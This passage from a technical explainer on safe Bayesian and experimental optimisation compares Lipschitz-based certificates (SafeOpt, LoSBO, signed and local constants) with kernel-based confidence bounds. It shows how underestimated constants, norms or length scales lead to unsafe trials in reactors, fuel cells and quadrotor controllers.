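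Another constraint limits the amount of an unwanted by-product. Its two constants, one for temperature and one for mixing, are harder to find because both variables affect the reactions in complicated ways. With separate constants, the engineer can see which values are already known, though the others must still be found.

### Signed and local constants

Bunin and François refine the separate constants further. A **signed constant** treats increases and decreases differently. Instead of one limit aᵢ on the size of the slope, the engineer gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ:

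lᵢ ≤ slope of f in variable i ≤ uᵢ.

A **local constant** has to hold only in the box that has the old setting and the new one at opposite corners. With Δᵢ for the change in variable i, their theorem then gives, in the notation used here,

f(x') ≥ f(x) + Σᵢ min(lᵢΔᵢ, uᵢΔᵢ).

The minimum is lᵢΔᵢ if variable i increases and uᵢΔᵢ if it decreases. The theorem assumes that f has continuous partial derivatives, and the proof uses the change in f along the straight line between the two settings.

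Suppose the engineer knows that each extra degree in the heating example lowers the safety value by between 0.1 and 0.5. Then l = −0.5 and u = −0.1. Heating by 2 °C may use up the whole margin of 1, as before. Cooling by 2 °C adds at least 0.2 to the margin, which is enough for another 200 seconds of heating. With a symmetric constant of 0.5, the engineer would have to assume that the cooling could reduce the margin by 1.

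Physical laws often determine the sign of a slope even when they don't determine its size. In the stirred reactor, cooling the jacket is very unlikely to warm the contents, so the limits on that slope are 0 and 1. Bunin and François also mention a fuel-cell system whose voltage must stay above a minimum. Raising the current always lowers the voltage, so lowering the current can't push it below the minimum.

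Local constants help when f is steep in only part of the range. Bunin and François give the example of a function that is inversely proportional to a variable and grows without bound as the variable approaches zero. If f contains the term −1/x and x ranges from 0.1 to 2, the slope of that term reaches 100 at x = 0.1 but is at most 1 between x = 1 and x = 2. A step that stays between 1 and 2 can use the smaller constant, which makes the certified reach a hundred times as long.

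Their theorem also uses curvature. If f is convex in some of the variables, it lies above its tangent in those variables, so the slope at the measured setting can replace the worst slope in the box. An experimenter who knows this slope only approximately uses the least favourable value in its range. Bunin and François note, for example, that a fuel cell's power is a concave function of its current. An upper limit on power would therefore give a convex safety function. The proof first changes the variables in which f is convex and then the others.

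### Results from the case studies

Both case studies in Bunin and François use a single Euclidean constant, so they test the basic certificate and not these refinements. In the polystyrene simulation, the optimiser used a reactor model with two wrong rate constants, one 19% too low and the other 53% too high. Without a certificate, it approached the best switching times quickly but repeatedly produced batches below the required molecular weight. With the certificate and L = 3, every batch met the requirement, but the search approached the optimum more slowly.

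When the measurements were exact, the simulated gold plant also met its recovery requirement on every trial, including the small extra trials for estimating slopes. In the noisy version, Bunin and François also used the Lipschitz constant to reduce uncertainty about the true values. Each reading gives an interval for the true value, and because the constant limits the slope, an accurate upper or lower bound at one setting can narrow the interval at a nearby one. They compared the optimiser with and without this narrowing in 1,000 simulated noise patterns, each with 30 main trials after the starting one. Narrowing the intervals generally led to noticeably lower operating costs.

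The gold plant's margin of 0.2 protected a whole ball around each main setting, but the extra trials changed only one variable at a time, so separate constants could have reduced the margin. If each of the two variables had a constant of 2.83, giving a vector of Euclidean length 4, a margin of 0.14 would have been enough. The required recovery at each main setting would then have fallen from 75.8% to 75.6%.

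The best evidence for signed constants comes from Bunin, François and Bonvin (2014), in *Implementation techniques for the SCFO experimental optimization framework*. They tested an artificial problem with two variables and two unknown constraints. For one constraint, the safety value could fall by up to 10 per unit when the first variable decreased, but by at most 3 when it increased. The search had to increase that variable, so replacing the symmetric constant of 10 with the two signed ones cut the number of experiments needed to get near the optimum to roughly a third.

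*Sufficient Conditions* reports a larger gain from curvature, again on an artificial problem. An idealised algorithm that was given the location of the optimum ran for 200 iterations. Its performance score (lower is better) was 73.5 with ordinary separate constants. The score fell to 63.5 when the algorithm used the known curvature in one variable, to 22.2 when it used the curvature in the other, and to 8.2 when it used both. The researchers wrote the constraint functions themselves, so they knew the curvature assumption was true. This is rarely certain on a real machine, and Bunin and colleagues warn that a false curvature assumption can lead to unsafe trials.

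### More constants that can be wrong

With ten variables and three safety functions, the basic method needs three Lipschitz constants. Using separate constants for each variable raises the number to 30, and using signed ones raises it to 60. If an engineer is 99% sure of each of 30 constants and the errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only about 74%. Comparing this with three constants is not quite fair, because each of those must hold in every direction. Still, one wrong constant among the 30 is enough to invalidate a certificate whenever its variable changes.

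A tight certificate also has less hidden slack to absorb errors in the constants. Suppose the safety value in the heating example can really change by 0.002 per second, twice the assumed limit. At the edge of the diamond, 1,000 seconds from the trial, it could fall by 2, which is twice the margin. At the edge of the best ellipse, it could fall by 1.41. The wasteful ellipse in degrees and seconds reaches only 2 seconds, where the fall is at most 0.004, so it would have been safe in practice despite the error. This protection is accidental, because all three regions would contain unsafe settings if the temperature constant were half its true value.

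Setting a constant to zero requires particular care because it removes all limits on that variable. Suppose the stirred reactor is 5 °C below its maximum temperature and the engineer sets the constant for mixing speed to 0. If each extra revolution per minute actually warms the contents by 0.02 °C, an increase of 300 revolutions per minute would take the reactor 1 °C over the limit. A small positive constant would have limited how far the search could raise the speed.

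Engineers can treat some variables differently from others. An engineer who understands temperature well but not the other nine variables can use a separate constant for temperature and a single Euclidean constant for the rest. Adding the largest possible loss from each group bounds the total loss, by the same argument of changing one group of variables at a time.

### Time as a variable with its own constant

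Bunin and colleagues handle drift by treating clock time as an extra variable with its own constant. The certificate subtracts the possible drift along with the losses from changing the other variables. A single norm over time and temperature would require deciding how many hours count as one degree, which separate constants avoid.

The experimenter cannot hold time fixed or reverse it, unlike the other variables. Even repeating the last setting may therefore not be certified as safe, if the possible drift since its measurement exceeds its safety margin.

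Bunin and colleagues then find the most recent trial whose margin still covers the drift up to the next trial, and start the next step from there. If no trial qualifies, they suggest returning to the one with the best worst-case value, or to a setting known in advance to be safe. The trial with the best worst-case value may still be unsafe, so the operator has to shut the system down if a violation would be serious enough.

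In a test of 200 experiments on a drifting version of the artificial problem, every experiment met the constraints, even when the safe region was shrinking. While the region was shrinking, the search often had too little time to follow the moving optimum, especially after experiment 150, because it had to keep returning to the safe region. If the shrinking had continued for 1,000 experiments, no safe setting would have remained. When the drift enlarged the safe region, a signed time constant could count the improvement as extra margin.

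TVSafeOpt applies the same idea to SafeOpt. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, assume a limit L(t) on how much any safety value can change between time t and the next step. Before combining an old confidence interval with a new one, the algorithm widens the old one by the latest time limit at both ends. It then certifies x' if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

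low(x) − L · d(x, x') − L(t) ≥ 0,

with the threshold at zero. Unlike SafeOpt's safe set, this one can shrink, and if it becomes empty, the algorithm stops. Li and colleagues prove that all certified settings are safe with high probability, provided that the Lipschitz limits and the usual bound on the RKHS norm are correct. Their guarantee of finding a nearly optimal setting covers only periods in which the functions have stopped changing.

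In an artificial example, the safe region moved back and forth, so the seed was sometimes unsafe. SafeOpt continued to classify the seed as safe, while TVSafeOpt removed it. Li and colleagues also simulated three gas compressors under changing demand and wear. TVSafeOpt's safe sets still contained unsafe settings, but 73.9% fewer than SafeOpt's. They also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative shortfall from the best possible performance was 74.9% higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Lipschitz constants for both settings and time are hard to estimate, and they offer a version that uses only the confidence bounds.

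### Categories and structured designs

A choice among three catalysts has no natural distance. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would put catalyst 3 twice as far from catalyst 1 as catalyst 2 is, for no chemical reason. Counting every swap as a distance of 1 avoids this, but L then has to be large enough to cover the most dangerous swap. A valid constant always exists, because any function on a finite list is Lipschitz under any metric, but it may be too large to certify anything.

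Separate constants allow a table of limits, one for each pair of categories. Suppose that replacing catalyst A with B changes the safety value by at most 0.6, while replacing A with C may change it by as much as 5. If a trial with A has a margin of 1 and the engineer uses a constant of 5 for every swap, neither replacement can be certified. With the table, the engineer can certify B, and the remaining margin of 0.4 allows a temperature change of 0.8 °C in the same trial. The limits have to hold at every temperature and heating time in the range, not only at those where someone has compared the catalysts. The engineer still can't certify C from this trial, and if no trial with A or B has a large enough margin for the swap, the search needs a separate safe seed for C.

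Another option is to replace each category with numerical variables for its measured properties, such as a catalyst's activity. This works only if those properties account for every difference that matters to safety. If activity were the only property used, two catalysts with the same activity would be at distance zero, and the Lipschitz assumption would imply that they are equally safe in otherwise identical trials.

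Structured designs such as circuits, molecules and control programs raise a similar difficulty. The distance between two designs can be measured by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, but a single edit may be harmless or disastrous. Reversing one sign in a feedback controller, for example, can make it push a machine away from its target instead of towards it. With a constant large enough to cover this edit, almost nothing can be certified, even though most other single edits might be safe.

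Sometimes two kinds of design can be described by the same parameters. For example, a controller that responds only to the present error is a PID controller with two of its weights set to zero, so an engineer can move from it to a full PID controller in small certified steps by gradually increasing those weights. Two different catalysts may have no such intermediate designs between them, in which case the search has to switch in a single step.

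## Assuming a kernel instead of a slope limit

Every certificate so far needs at least one slope limit from the engineer. A popular variant of SafeOpt appears to need none. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the Lipschitz constant because they saw it as one more number to tune. Their version certifies a setting x whenever the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound reaches the threshold:

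μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h.

The original SafeOpt takes this bound at an already certified setting and subtracts L times the distance to the new setting, whereas the variant applies the bound directly at the new setting. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026), a common approach is to restrict trials to regions that are safe with high probability under such a model.

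Without cones, the algorithm needs another way to recognise expanders. For each candidate x, it updates the model with a hypothetical reading equal to the upper confidence bound at x, then checks whether any new setting would pass. This takes a lot of computing, so the algorithm starts with the most uncertain candidate, works downwards and stops at the first expander.

In their longer paper on safety constraints, Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that they dropped the Lipschitz constant because a wrong value makes the search either too conservative or unsafe, and because the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness, which they find more intuitive to specify. They prove that the variant without the constant is still safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that β comes from a valid bound on the RKHS norm. They found it difficult to prove that this variant explores the whole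 reachable safe set.

The first test was on a small quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways. The algorithm chose two controller gains from a grid of 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the vehicle. It started from a stable but poor controller, used β = 2 and found a fast, smooth one in 30 flights, all of them safe. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with an unstable controller, because the model was most uncertain about it.

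In the run on eleven settings, β takes over the role of L. With β = 3, the confidence bounds alone certify neither neighbour of the seed, so the variant would never leave it. With β = 2, the neighbours' lower bound is 0.29, and both are certified.

A setting can also lose its certificate, because this variant does not intersect each interval with earlier ones. If the second trial returns 2.1 at setting 3, the model's estimated slope is steep, and the lower bound at setting 1 falls to −0.03. Setting 1 then drops out of the safe set, although its true value is 0.8.

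### The distance that a kernel defines

Dropping L does not remove the metric. Any kernel defines a distance between settings, the **kernel metric**:

d_k(x, x') = √(k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x')).

Two settings are close in this metric if the kernel relates their values strongly. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out a classic result: every function f with a finite RKHS norm ‖f‖ satisfies

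|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x').

The RKHS norm is therefore a Lipschitz constant for the kernel metric. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the function space that the kernel generates, the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the bump k(·, x) centred at x.
2. The difference f(x) − f(x') is then the inner product of f with the difference between two bumps.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖f‖ times the length of that difference, which is d_k(x, x').

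*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) derives the same inequality and likewise describes the norm as a kind of Lipschitz constant.

For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance, k(x, x) is 1, so

d_k(x, x')² = 2 · (1 − exp(−d(x, x')²/2ℓ²)).

Since 1 − e^(−u) is never more than u, the right-hand side is at most d(x, x')²/ℓ². It follows that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ (‖f‖/ℓ) · d(x, x').

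In the ordinary metric, f has a Lipschitz constant of at most the norm of f divided by the length scale. Supplying a norm bound and a length scale therefore also sets a slope limit, even if the program never displays it.

The length scale in the run on eleven settings was two steps. When the readings contain no noise, the proofs allow β to equal the norm bound, so β = 3 amounts to assuming a norm of at most 3 and a slope of at most 1.5 per step. With β = 2, the slope limit is 1 per step, the same as the Lipschitz constant in the original run. This explains why a margin of 1.4 reached the neighbouring settings with β = 2 but not with β = 3.

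Neither value of β is valid for that function. The function equals 2.1 at setting 3 and 2.6 at setting 10, and no function with those two values has a norm below 3.3. A valid bound therefore implies a slope limit of at least about 1.7 per step, although f never changes by more than 1 per step. With such a bound, the variant could not leave the seed, although the original cones could.

The kernel assumption is also stronger than a slope limit, because it restricts the shape of f as well as its steepness. Functions with a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable. The worst case behind the Lipschitz certificate is a function made of cones, which has no finite norm because of its sharp corners. Excluding such functions lets the model certify more in some places. After the second trial in the original run, the cone from setting 3 guaranteed a value of at least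 1.1 at setting 4. The model's lower bound there was 1.32, but the extra 0.22 is reliable only if the kernel and β are suitable.

The two metrics behave quite differently over long distances. With a unit-variance squared exponential kernel, d_k never exceeds √2, however far apart the settings are, and it almost reaches that value at three length scales. If f has a norm of 3, any two of its values therefore differ by at most about 4.2. Fiedler also notes that the kernel metric generally does not depend on any distance already defined on the settings. An engineer's own distance therefore matters only if the kernel uses it.

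*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces L · d(x, x') in SafeOpt's rule with ‖f‖ · d_k(x, x'). This removes the separate constant L, but the norm now affects both the slope of the cone and β, which is the norm plus a term for the noise. If the assumed norm is too small, the cone starts too high and falls too slowly.

### Length scales as units for the variables

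With several variables, a kernel usually has a separate length scale ℓᵢ for each and depends on the scaled distance

r(x, x') = √((Δ₁/ℓ₁)² + … + (Δₙ/ℓₙ)²),

where Δᵢ is the change in variable i. This is the weighted Euclidean norm again, with each variable measured in units of its own length scale. The ratios between the length scales fix how much a degree counts relative to a second.

Suppose the engineer in the heating example chooses length scales of 4 °C and 2,000 seconds. The known slope limits are 0.5 per degree and 0.001 per second, or 2 per length scale in each variable. If f can be that steep in both variables at once, its norm must be at least √(2² + 2²) = 2.83. With a margin of 1 and this value as the norm bound, the slope limit certifies changes of up to 0.354 length scales, which is 1.41 °C or 707 seconds. The certified region is the best ellipse from the earlier comparison of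 units.

If the engineer instead enters a length scale of 8 °C and keeps the norm bound, the implied slope limit for temperature falls from 0.71 to 0.35 per degree, which is below the known limit of 0.5. The certificate then covers changes of up to 2.83 °C, over which f could fall by 1.41. Overstating a length scale has the same effect as rescaling a variable without converting L.

Berkenkamp and colleagues used the Matérn kernel, which produces less smooth functions than the squared exponential. They say that the slope the kernel implies with high probability depends on the ratio κ/ℓ, where κ is the standard deviation that the model assigns to f before any readings and ℓ is the length scale. They advise choosing a large κ and small length scales when in doubt, and accept that the search then needs more trials. For the quadrotor they set both length scales to 0.05, a fourteenth of the range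 of each gain.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often re-estimates the length scales as readings arrive. Berkenkamp and colleagues fix them beforehand, because the model determines where readings are taken, and bounds refitted to such readings are not guaranteed to contain the true function. This risk is especially high in a safe search, where similar early readings can lead to a long length-scale estimate, and the model can then certify settings far beyond the data.

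In LoSBO, by contrast, a bad length scale can only waste trials. Fiedler and colleagues also built LoS-GP-UCB, a version for problems with more variables, which picks the setting with the highest upper confidence bound inside the certified balls. In benchmark tests with two, six and ten variables, they set the length scale to 1/L. For a function with a norm of 1, this makes the slope limit implied by the kernel equal to L.

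### Experiments with a wrong β, norm or length scale

The theorems give a formula for calculating β from the norm bound, but Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used it. Published applications set β to 2, 3 or 4 instead.

To see how often β = 2 fails, they generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 random data sets from each. On average, a function left the confidence band at one or more points for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band was far less reliable for some functions than for others.

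A failure of the confidence band leads to an unsafe trial only if the lower bound is too high at an unsafe setting and the search then tries that setting. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran the algorithms, again on 100 one-variable functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 times on each function. They set the threshold for each function slightly below its average value, so that part of the range was unsafe. The SafeOpt runs used cones as well as confidence bounds, with the same Lipschitz constant as LoSBO. The test did not include the variant without L.

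| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

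Final performance measures how far the recommended setting has risen from the threshold towards the maximum of f.

SafeOpt's guarantee applies to each function separately, since an engineer has only one machine. The 0.859% in the second row therefore does not show that the guarantee held, even though it is below the 1% failure probability the researchers permitted. For the worst function, a norm bound four times too small led to an unsafe trial in 1,338 of 10,000 runs (13.4%).

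The correct norm bound prevented every unsafe trial, but almost a third of the runs could not start because β was so large. The model's noise variance was set to 0.01, so with a kernel of unit variance, one reading leaves an uncertainty σ of about 0.1 at the measured setting. A norm of 10 makes β at least 10, which puts the lower bound there at least 1 below the prediction. The reading certifies nothing unless the seed's margin is larger than this deduction, and doubling the norm bound doubles the deduction. LoSBO subtracts only its noise bound, which was 0.02 in the main experiments.

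This makes it hard to choose a cautious norm bound. Fiedler and colleagues point out that users have no intuition for the norm, so they cannot tell which bounds would be cautious. Here a factor of two was enough to stop most runs.

They also tested wrong length scales, using Matérn kernels and otherwise correct assumptions. When the model's length scale was four times too long, SafeOpt made unsafe trials. It is unclear how often this happened because the paper's numbers contradict each other. It reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. Both numbers appear in the preprint and the published version.

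The run on eleven settings shows how such an error arises in the variant without L. With a length scale of eight steps instead of two and β = 2, the first reading of 1.4 gives setting 7, five steps away, a lower bound of 0.01. The rule certifies setting 7, although its true value is −0.4. It is also the most uncertain of the certified settings and a possible maximum, so the algorithm would try it next. Choosing the setting with the widest interval is efficient when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, it favours the settings whose bounds are most likely to be wrong.

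A length scale five times too short had the opposite effect and slowed both SafeOpt and LoSBO. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions that came from a Matérn kernel made no visible difference to performance as long as the length scale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale mattered more here than the type of kernel.

### How far the comparison favours LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues calculated LoSBO's Lipschitz constant from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%, but an engineer would not have the true function. The proof rules out unsafe trials when the constant and noise bound are valid, so the zeros in LoSBO's row don't show how often a constant chosen in practice would be valid. The table includes SafeOpt with a norm bound four times too small, but not LoSBO with a Lipschitz constant four times too small.

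The fairest comparison is between LoSBO and SafeOpt with a norm bound of 10. SafeOpt had the correct kernel and norm and the same Lipschitz constant, and neither algorithm made an unsafe trial. LoSBO still started far more often and ended with better settings. This is good evidence that the confidence bounds are more conservative than the Lipschitz bound on smooth functions of one variable with little noise. With noisier readings, SafeOpt could do better than LoSBO because it averages repeated readings and LoSBO does not.

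Fiedler and colleagues suggest that an engineer can get a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, but they know of no realistic case in which anyone has derived a numerical upper bound on the RKHS norm from such knowledge. Of the many formulas for the norm, one treats it as a kind of energy that weights rapid oscillations heavily, and others build it up from the values of f at finitely many settings. These formulas help to explain what the norm measures, but they do not turn a statement such as "one more degree changes f by at most 0.5" into a bound on the norm.

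Berkenkamp and colleagues find kernels more intuitive than Lipschitz constants. This conflicts less than it seems to with the other group's view, because the two groups are mostly talking about different numbers. A length scale is fairly easy to picture, but the norm is not, and using a constant β hides it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues say that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial instead of over the whole run. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, a setting whose lower bound sits at the threshold with β = 2 would have a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Twenty independent trials of that kind would include an unsafe one more than a third of the time. Most trials have larger margins, so the real figure is lower, but this cautious search can still include unsafe trials. Fiedler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the successful applications of SafeOpt.

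### Estimating the norm from data

If nobody can derive the norm, the readings can still give a lower limit on it, but in general finite data give no upper limit. Standard kernel interpolation picks the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass through the readings, and the true function's norm can be any amount larger. In the run on eleven settings, the lower limit is 1.4 after the first reading and 2.3 after the second. Further readings may raise it but cannot lower it.

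Existing heuristics estimate the norm from where this lower limit appears to level off as data accumulate. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) instead proposes inferring the norm from how fast the interpolation error shrinks as points are added. Measuring that rate requires a series of increasingly dense samples, which are easier to collect from a simulator than from a machine where every sample already has to be safe.

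In work from 2024 and 2025, Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data with a probabilistic guarantee. Any such guarantee needs a further assumption about f, because two functions can agree at every measured setting and still have very different norms. That assumption may be easier to defend than an assumed value for the norm, and the estimate can adapt to the machine. But the problem is not settled, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, a late 2025 paper by Tokmak and two colleagues, again assumes the norm is known.

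*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a tighter error bound for normally distributed noise, which enlarges the certified region. This could help with the runs that never start, but it cannot correct a kernel that does not fit the machine.

### Borrowing knowledge from related tasks

Data from earlier tasks can also be useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues add a context to the model, such as the speed at which the quadrotor flies, and multiply the kernel over settings by a second kernel over contexts. A reading taken at one speed then gives information about the same gains at another speed.

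For example, suppose a noise-free reading at low speed is 2, the threshold is 0 and β is 3. If the kernel gives the two speeds a correlation of 0.9, the lower bound for the same gains at high speed is 0.9 × 2 − 3 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.49, so the setting is certified at high speed before anyone has flown it there. With a correlation of 0.8, the lower bound is −0.2 and the setting is not certified. The correlation sets the distance between tasks, so overstating the correlation is the same kind of error as choosing too long a length scale.

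Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety for all contexts jointly, under the same norm assumption. They also require at least one certified setting in every context that occurs. If a new context has none, the algorithm has to stop and ask an expert.

An engineer with records from many similar machines can learn the prior from them, by choosing the length scales, the variance and β so that the confidence bounds would have held on all the earlier machines. The prior is then checked against past data instead of resting on a guess about an abstract norm, and the engineer can learn from the unsafe trials in those records without running new ones. The certificate now depends on the new machine resembling the old ones. If it has a steeper drop than any of them, the learned prior will be too optimistic, and an unsafe trial may be the first evidence of this.

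## Where the Lipschitz constant comes from, and the harm when it is too small

Someone has to choose L before the first trial, and if it is too small, the certificates are wrong. In the earlier numerical example, the reading guaranteed a safety value of 2.5, and L = 2 gave a certified radius of 1.25. If f falls by 4 per unit of distance, its value at the edge of that radius can be 2.5 − 4 × 1.25 = −2.5, and the program would approve a setting whose safety value is 2.5 below the threshold.

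In general, if the true constant is L* and the margin is m, an approved setting can lie as far as

m · (L*/L − 1)

below the threshold. If the true constant is 10% larger than the assumed one, this is a tenth of the margin. If it is four times as large, this is three times the margin. The possible fall grows with the margin, so the most reassuring readings permit the longest steps and the worst outcomes.

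Underestimating the Lipschitz constant does more harm when there are more variables. If the estimate L is below the true constant L*, the guarantee holds only for settings whose distance from the centre of the certified region is at most L/L* times the certified radius. When L is half of L*, these settings make up half of the region with one variable, a quarter with two and about a thousandth with ten.

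The readings before a harmful trial may give no warning. Suppose f is 4.5 at x = 0, falls by 0.5 per unit as far as x = 4, and then falls by 4 per unit. The noise is negligible, the threshold is 0 and the safe seed is x = 0. With L = 2, a search could go like this:

| Trial | Setting | Reading | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
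| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 5.25 | −2.5 | – |

After four trials, the steepest slope between any two readings is 0.5, so L = 2 looks four times larger than necessary. The fifth trial is unsafe. It is at the edge of the certified region, where the models in SafeOpt and LoSBO are often least certain. A shorter step to x = 4.5 would have returned 0.5, a fall of 2 in half a unit, and safely shown that L = 2 was too small. But if f fell by 40 per unit beyond x = 4, the shorter step would have been unsafe too.

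### Readings can refute a constant but never confirm it

As explained earlier, two readings that differ by more than L · d(x, x') + 2E refute L, provided that the noise bound is right. Rearranging the inequality gives a lower limit on the constant:

L ≥ (|y − y'| − 2E) / d(x, x').

In the earlier example, where readings half a unit apart differed by 2.3 and E was 0.5, this limit is 2.6.

Noise can hide an underestimate of L even during an unsafe trial. Suppose again that L = 2, the true slope is 4 and E = 0.5. The true value at x is 3.5, but the reading is 3. At distance 0.9, which is inside the certified radius, the true value is −0.1, which is unsafe, but the reading is 0.4, which looks safe. The two readings differ by 2.6, and the assumptions allow a difference of 2.8, so comparing them does not expose the underestimate either.

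No finite set of readings can confirm L, unless it covers every possible setting. To prove this, take any function f that fits the readings and has some Lipschitz constant K. Choose a setting z that nobody has measured, and let ρ be its distance from the nearest measured setting. Now cut a pit into f around z:

g(x) = f(x) − s · max(0, ρ − d(x, z)).

The pit has depth s · ρ at z and disappears at distance ρ, so g equals f at every measured setting. Between z and the nearest measured setting, a distance of ρ, g changes by at least (s − K) · ρ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least s − K, and s can be arbitrarily large. Since f and g would produce the same readings, no calculation from the readings can rule out g.

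This asymmetry remains when the constant is estimated statistically. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) constructs a lower confidence bound, a number that the true constant exceeds with a chosen probability. The bound approaches the true constant as sampling continues, so the paper suggests using it as an estimate and accepting a higher error rate so that it exceeds the true constant more often. This does not guarantee that the estimate will be large enough for one machine after a limited number of trials.

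A safe search also collects a biased sample, because it avoids the unsafe region, where f may be steepest. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001.

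If the settings form a continuous range, a steep slope that lies wholly inside the unsafe region does not invalidate a certificate. On the straight line from a safe setting to an unsafe one, f has to pass through the threshold first. If f falls by at most L per unit wherever it is above the threshold, it cannot reach the threshold within the certified radius. The danger is a steep drop that starts on the safe side, in a part nobody has measured, as in the run above.

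### Physical laws and approximate models

Readings cannot supply an upper limit on L, so the limit has to come from other knowledge. The best source, according to Bunin and François, is a well-established physical law. In the earlier example of a reactor's heating jacket, heat losses mean that the contents warm by at most one degree for each degree the jacket warms. This limit holds across the whole range, including at untried settings, but only if the law fits the reactor. If warming also speeds up a reaction that releases heat, the contents can warm by more than the jacket does.

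Often a law gives only the sign of a slope, as in the fuel cell described earlier. Bunin and François would get the size of that slope from the large amount of existing experimental data. In the polystyrene reactor, longer heating and shorter cooling raise the temperature, which generally favours the reactions that end a polymer chain, so the average molecular weight falls. An engineer can use this to set the sign of each slope.

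An approximate model can supply the missing slope bounds. Suppose the model's uncertain parameters θ lie in a set Θ. Bunin and François find the model's smallest and largest slopes in each variable over all settings in the range and all θ in Θ. The calculation may be slow, but a computer can finish it before the first trial.

For example, let the model be f(x) = 5 − θx², with x from 0 to 2 and θ from 0.5 to 1. Its slope is −2θx. An engineer who uses only θ = 0.5 gets L = 2, whereas the full parameter set Θ gives L = 4. The larger value is valid if the model has the right form and Θ contains the true θ. Either condition can fail. In the polystyrene simulation, ranges of ±20% around the model's two rate constants would have missed both true values. Bunin and François suggest widening the limits further for safety, but call this a heuristic.

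Even without a simple formula, a simulator can show how f changes between simulated settings, including unsafe ones, since a simulated crash does no damage. But the resulting estimate of L may be too small, either because the simulator misses a narrow pit between the settings it runs, as in the earlier example, or because it predicts values well but slopes badly. If its predictions are within 0.1 of the truth everywhere, the real f can still drop by 0.2 over a tiny distance where the simulation is flat. The estimated L is then wrong but the possible harm is small, so an engineer who trusts the 0.1 could subtract it from the predicted values instead of using L.

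### Expert judgement and sampled functions

An experienced operator can often estimate how much a quantity would change if one control moved across its whole range. This is useful when no law or model is available. But the operator's experience comes mostly from normal operation, so it has the same bias towards safe settings as the readings. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on how well the operator understands the settings that nobody uses.

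Another approach is to estimate L by sampling functions from a statistical model. Suppose someone draws 99 functions that agree with the readings so far and sets L to the steepest slope among them. If the machine's own function were drawn from the same distribution as the samples, each of the 100 functions would be equally likely to be the steepest, and the chance that L is too small would be 1%. That figure applies to a single estimate, so repeating the procedure after every trial would need a stronger argument.

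The method depends on the statistical model being right. *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that different functions drawn from a Gaussian process have different slopes, so L is a random quantity. Formulas exist for a probable upper limit on L, but they must be derived separately for each kernel and depend on the size of the search range. The paper concludes that estimating L this way is possible but not easy.

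Tokmak and colleagues use sampled functions to estimate the RKHS norm, and expect that a similar method could estimate Lipschitz constants with a guarantee. They acknowledge that the machine's function is fixed and that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it, so generating random functions imposes a prior assumption about what f is like. If none of the sampled functions has a cliff, the 1% figure does not apply to a machine whose function has one.

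### Slopes estimated from readings

When no model is available, Bunin and François fit a linear or quadratic function to a few experiments. They treat the confidence intervals of its coefficients as the uncertain parameters and calculate the slopes as before. In the run above, the first four readings lie on a straight line, so a linear fit would give a slope of exactly 0.5 with no uncertainty. A safety factor of 2 would raise the estimate to 1, but the search needed a factor of 8. The right factor depends on the unknown steepness of f where nobody has measured.

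Bunin and François then refine the estimate as readings arrive:

1. For each pair of experiments, check whether the readings differ by more than the current constant allows.
2. If they do, increase the constant and check again.
3. Stop when the constant agrees with every pair.

One suggested way to increase separate constants is to double them, which makes it possible to bound the number of unsafe trials. When noise is negligible, every unsafe trial in a certified region shows that the current L is too small. If the search starts with L = 2 and the true constant is 100, the values 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 are too small and 128 is valid, so at most six trials can be unsafe. This may be acceptable to someone who can tolerate six unsafe trials. If none can be tolerated, the check can come too late, although it may catch the error in time if f steepens gradually.

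After a refutation, the program also has to recalculate the whole safe set with the new constant. LoSBO's rule only adds settings, so without this step the program would keep those it had wrongly certified with the old constant.

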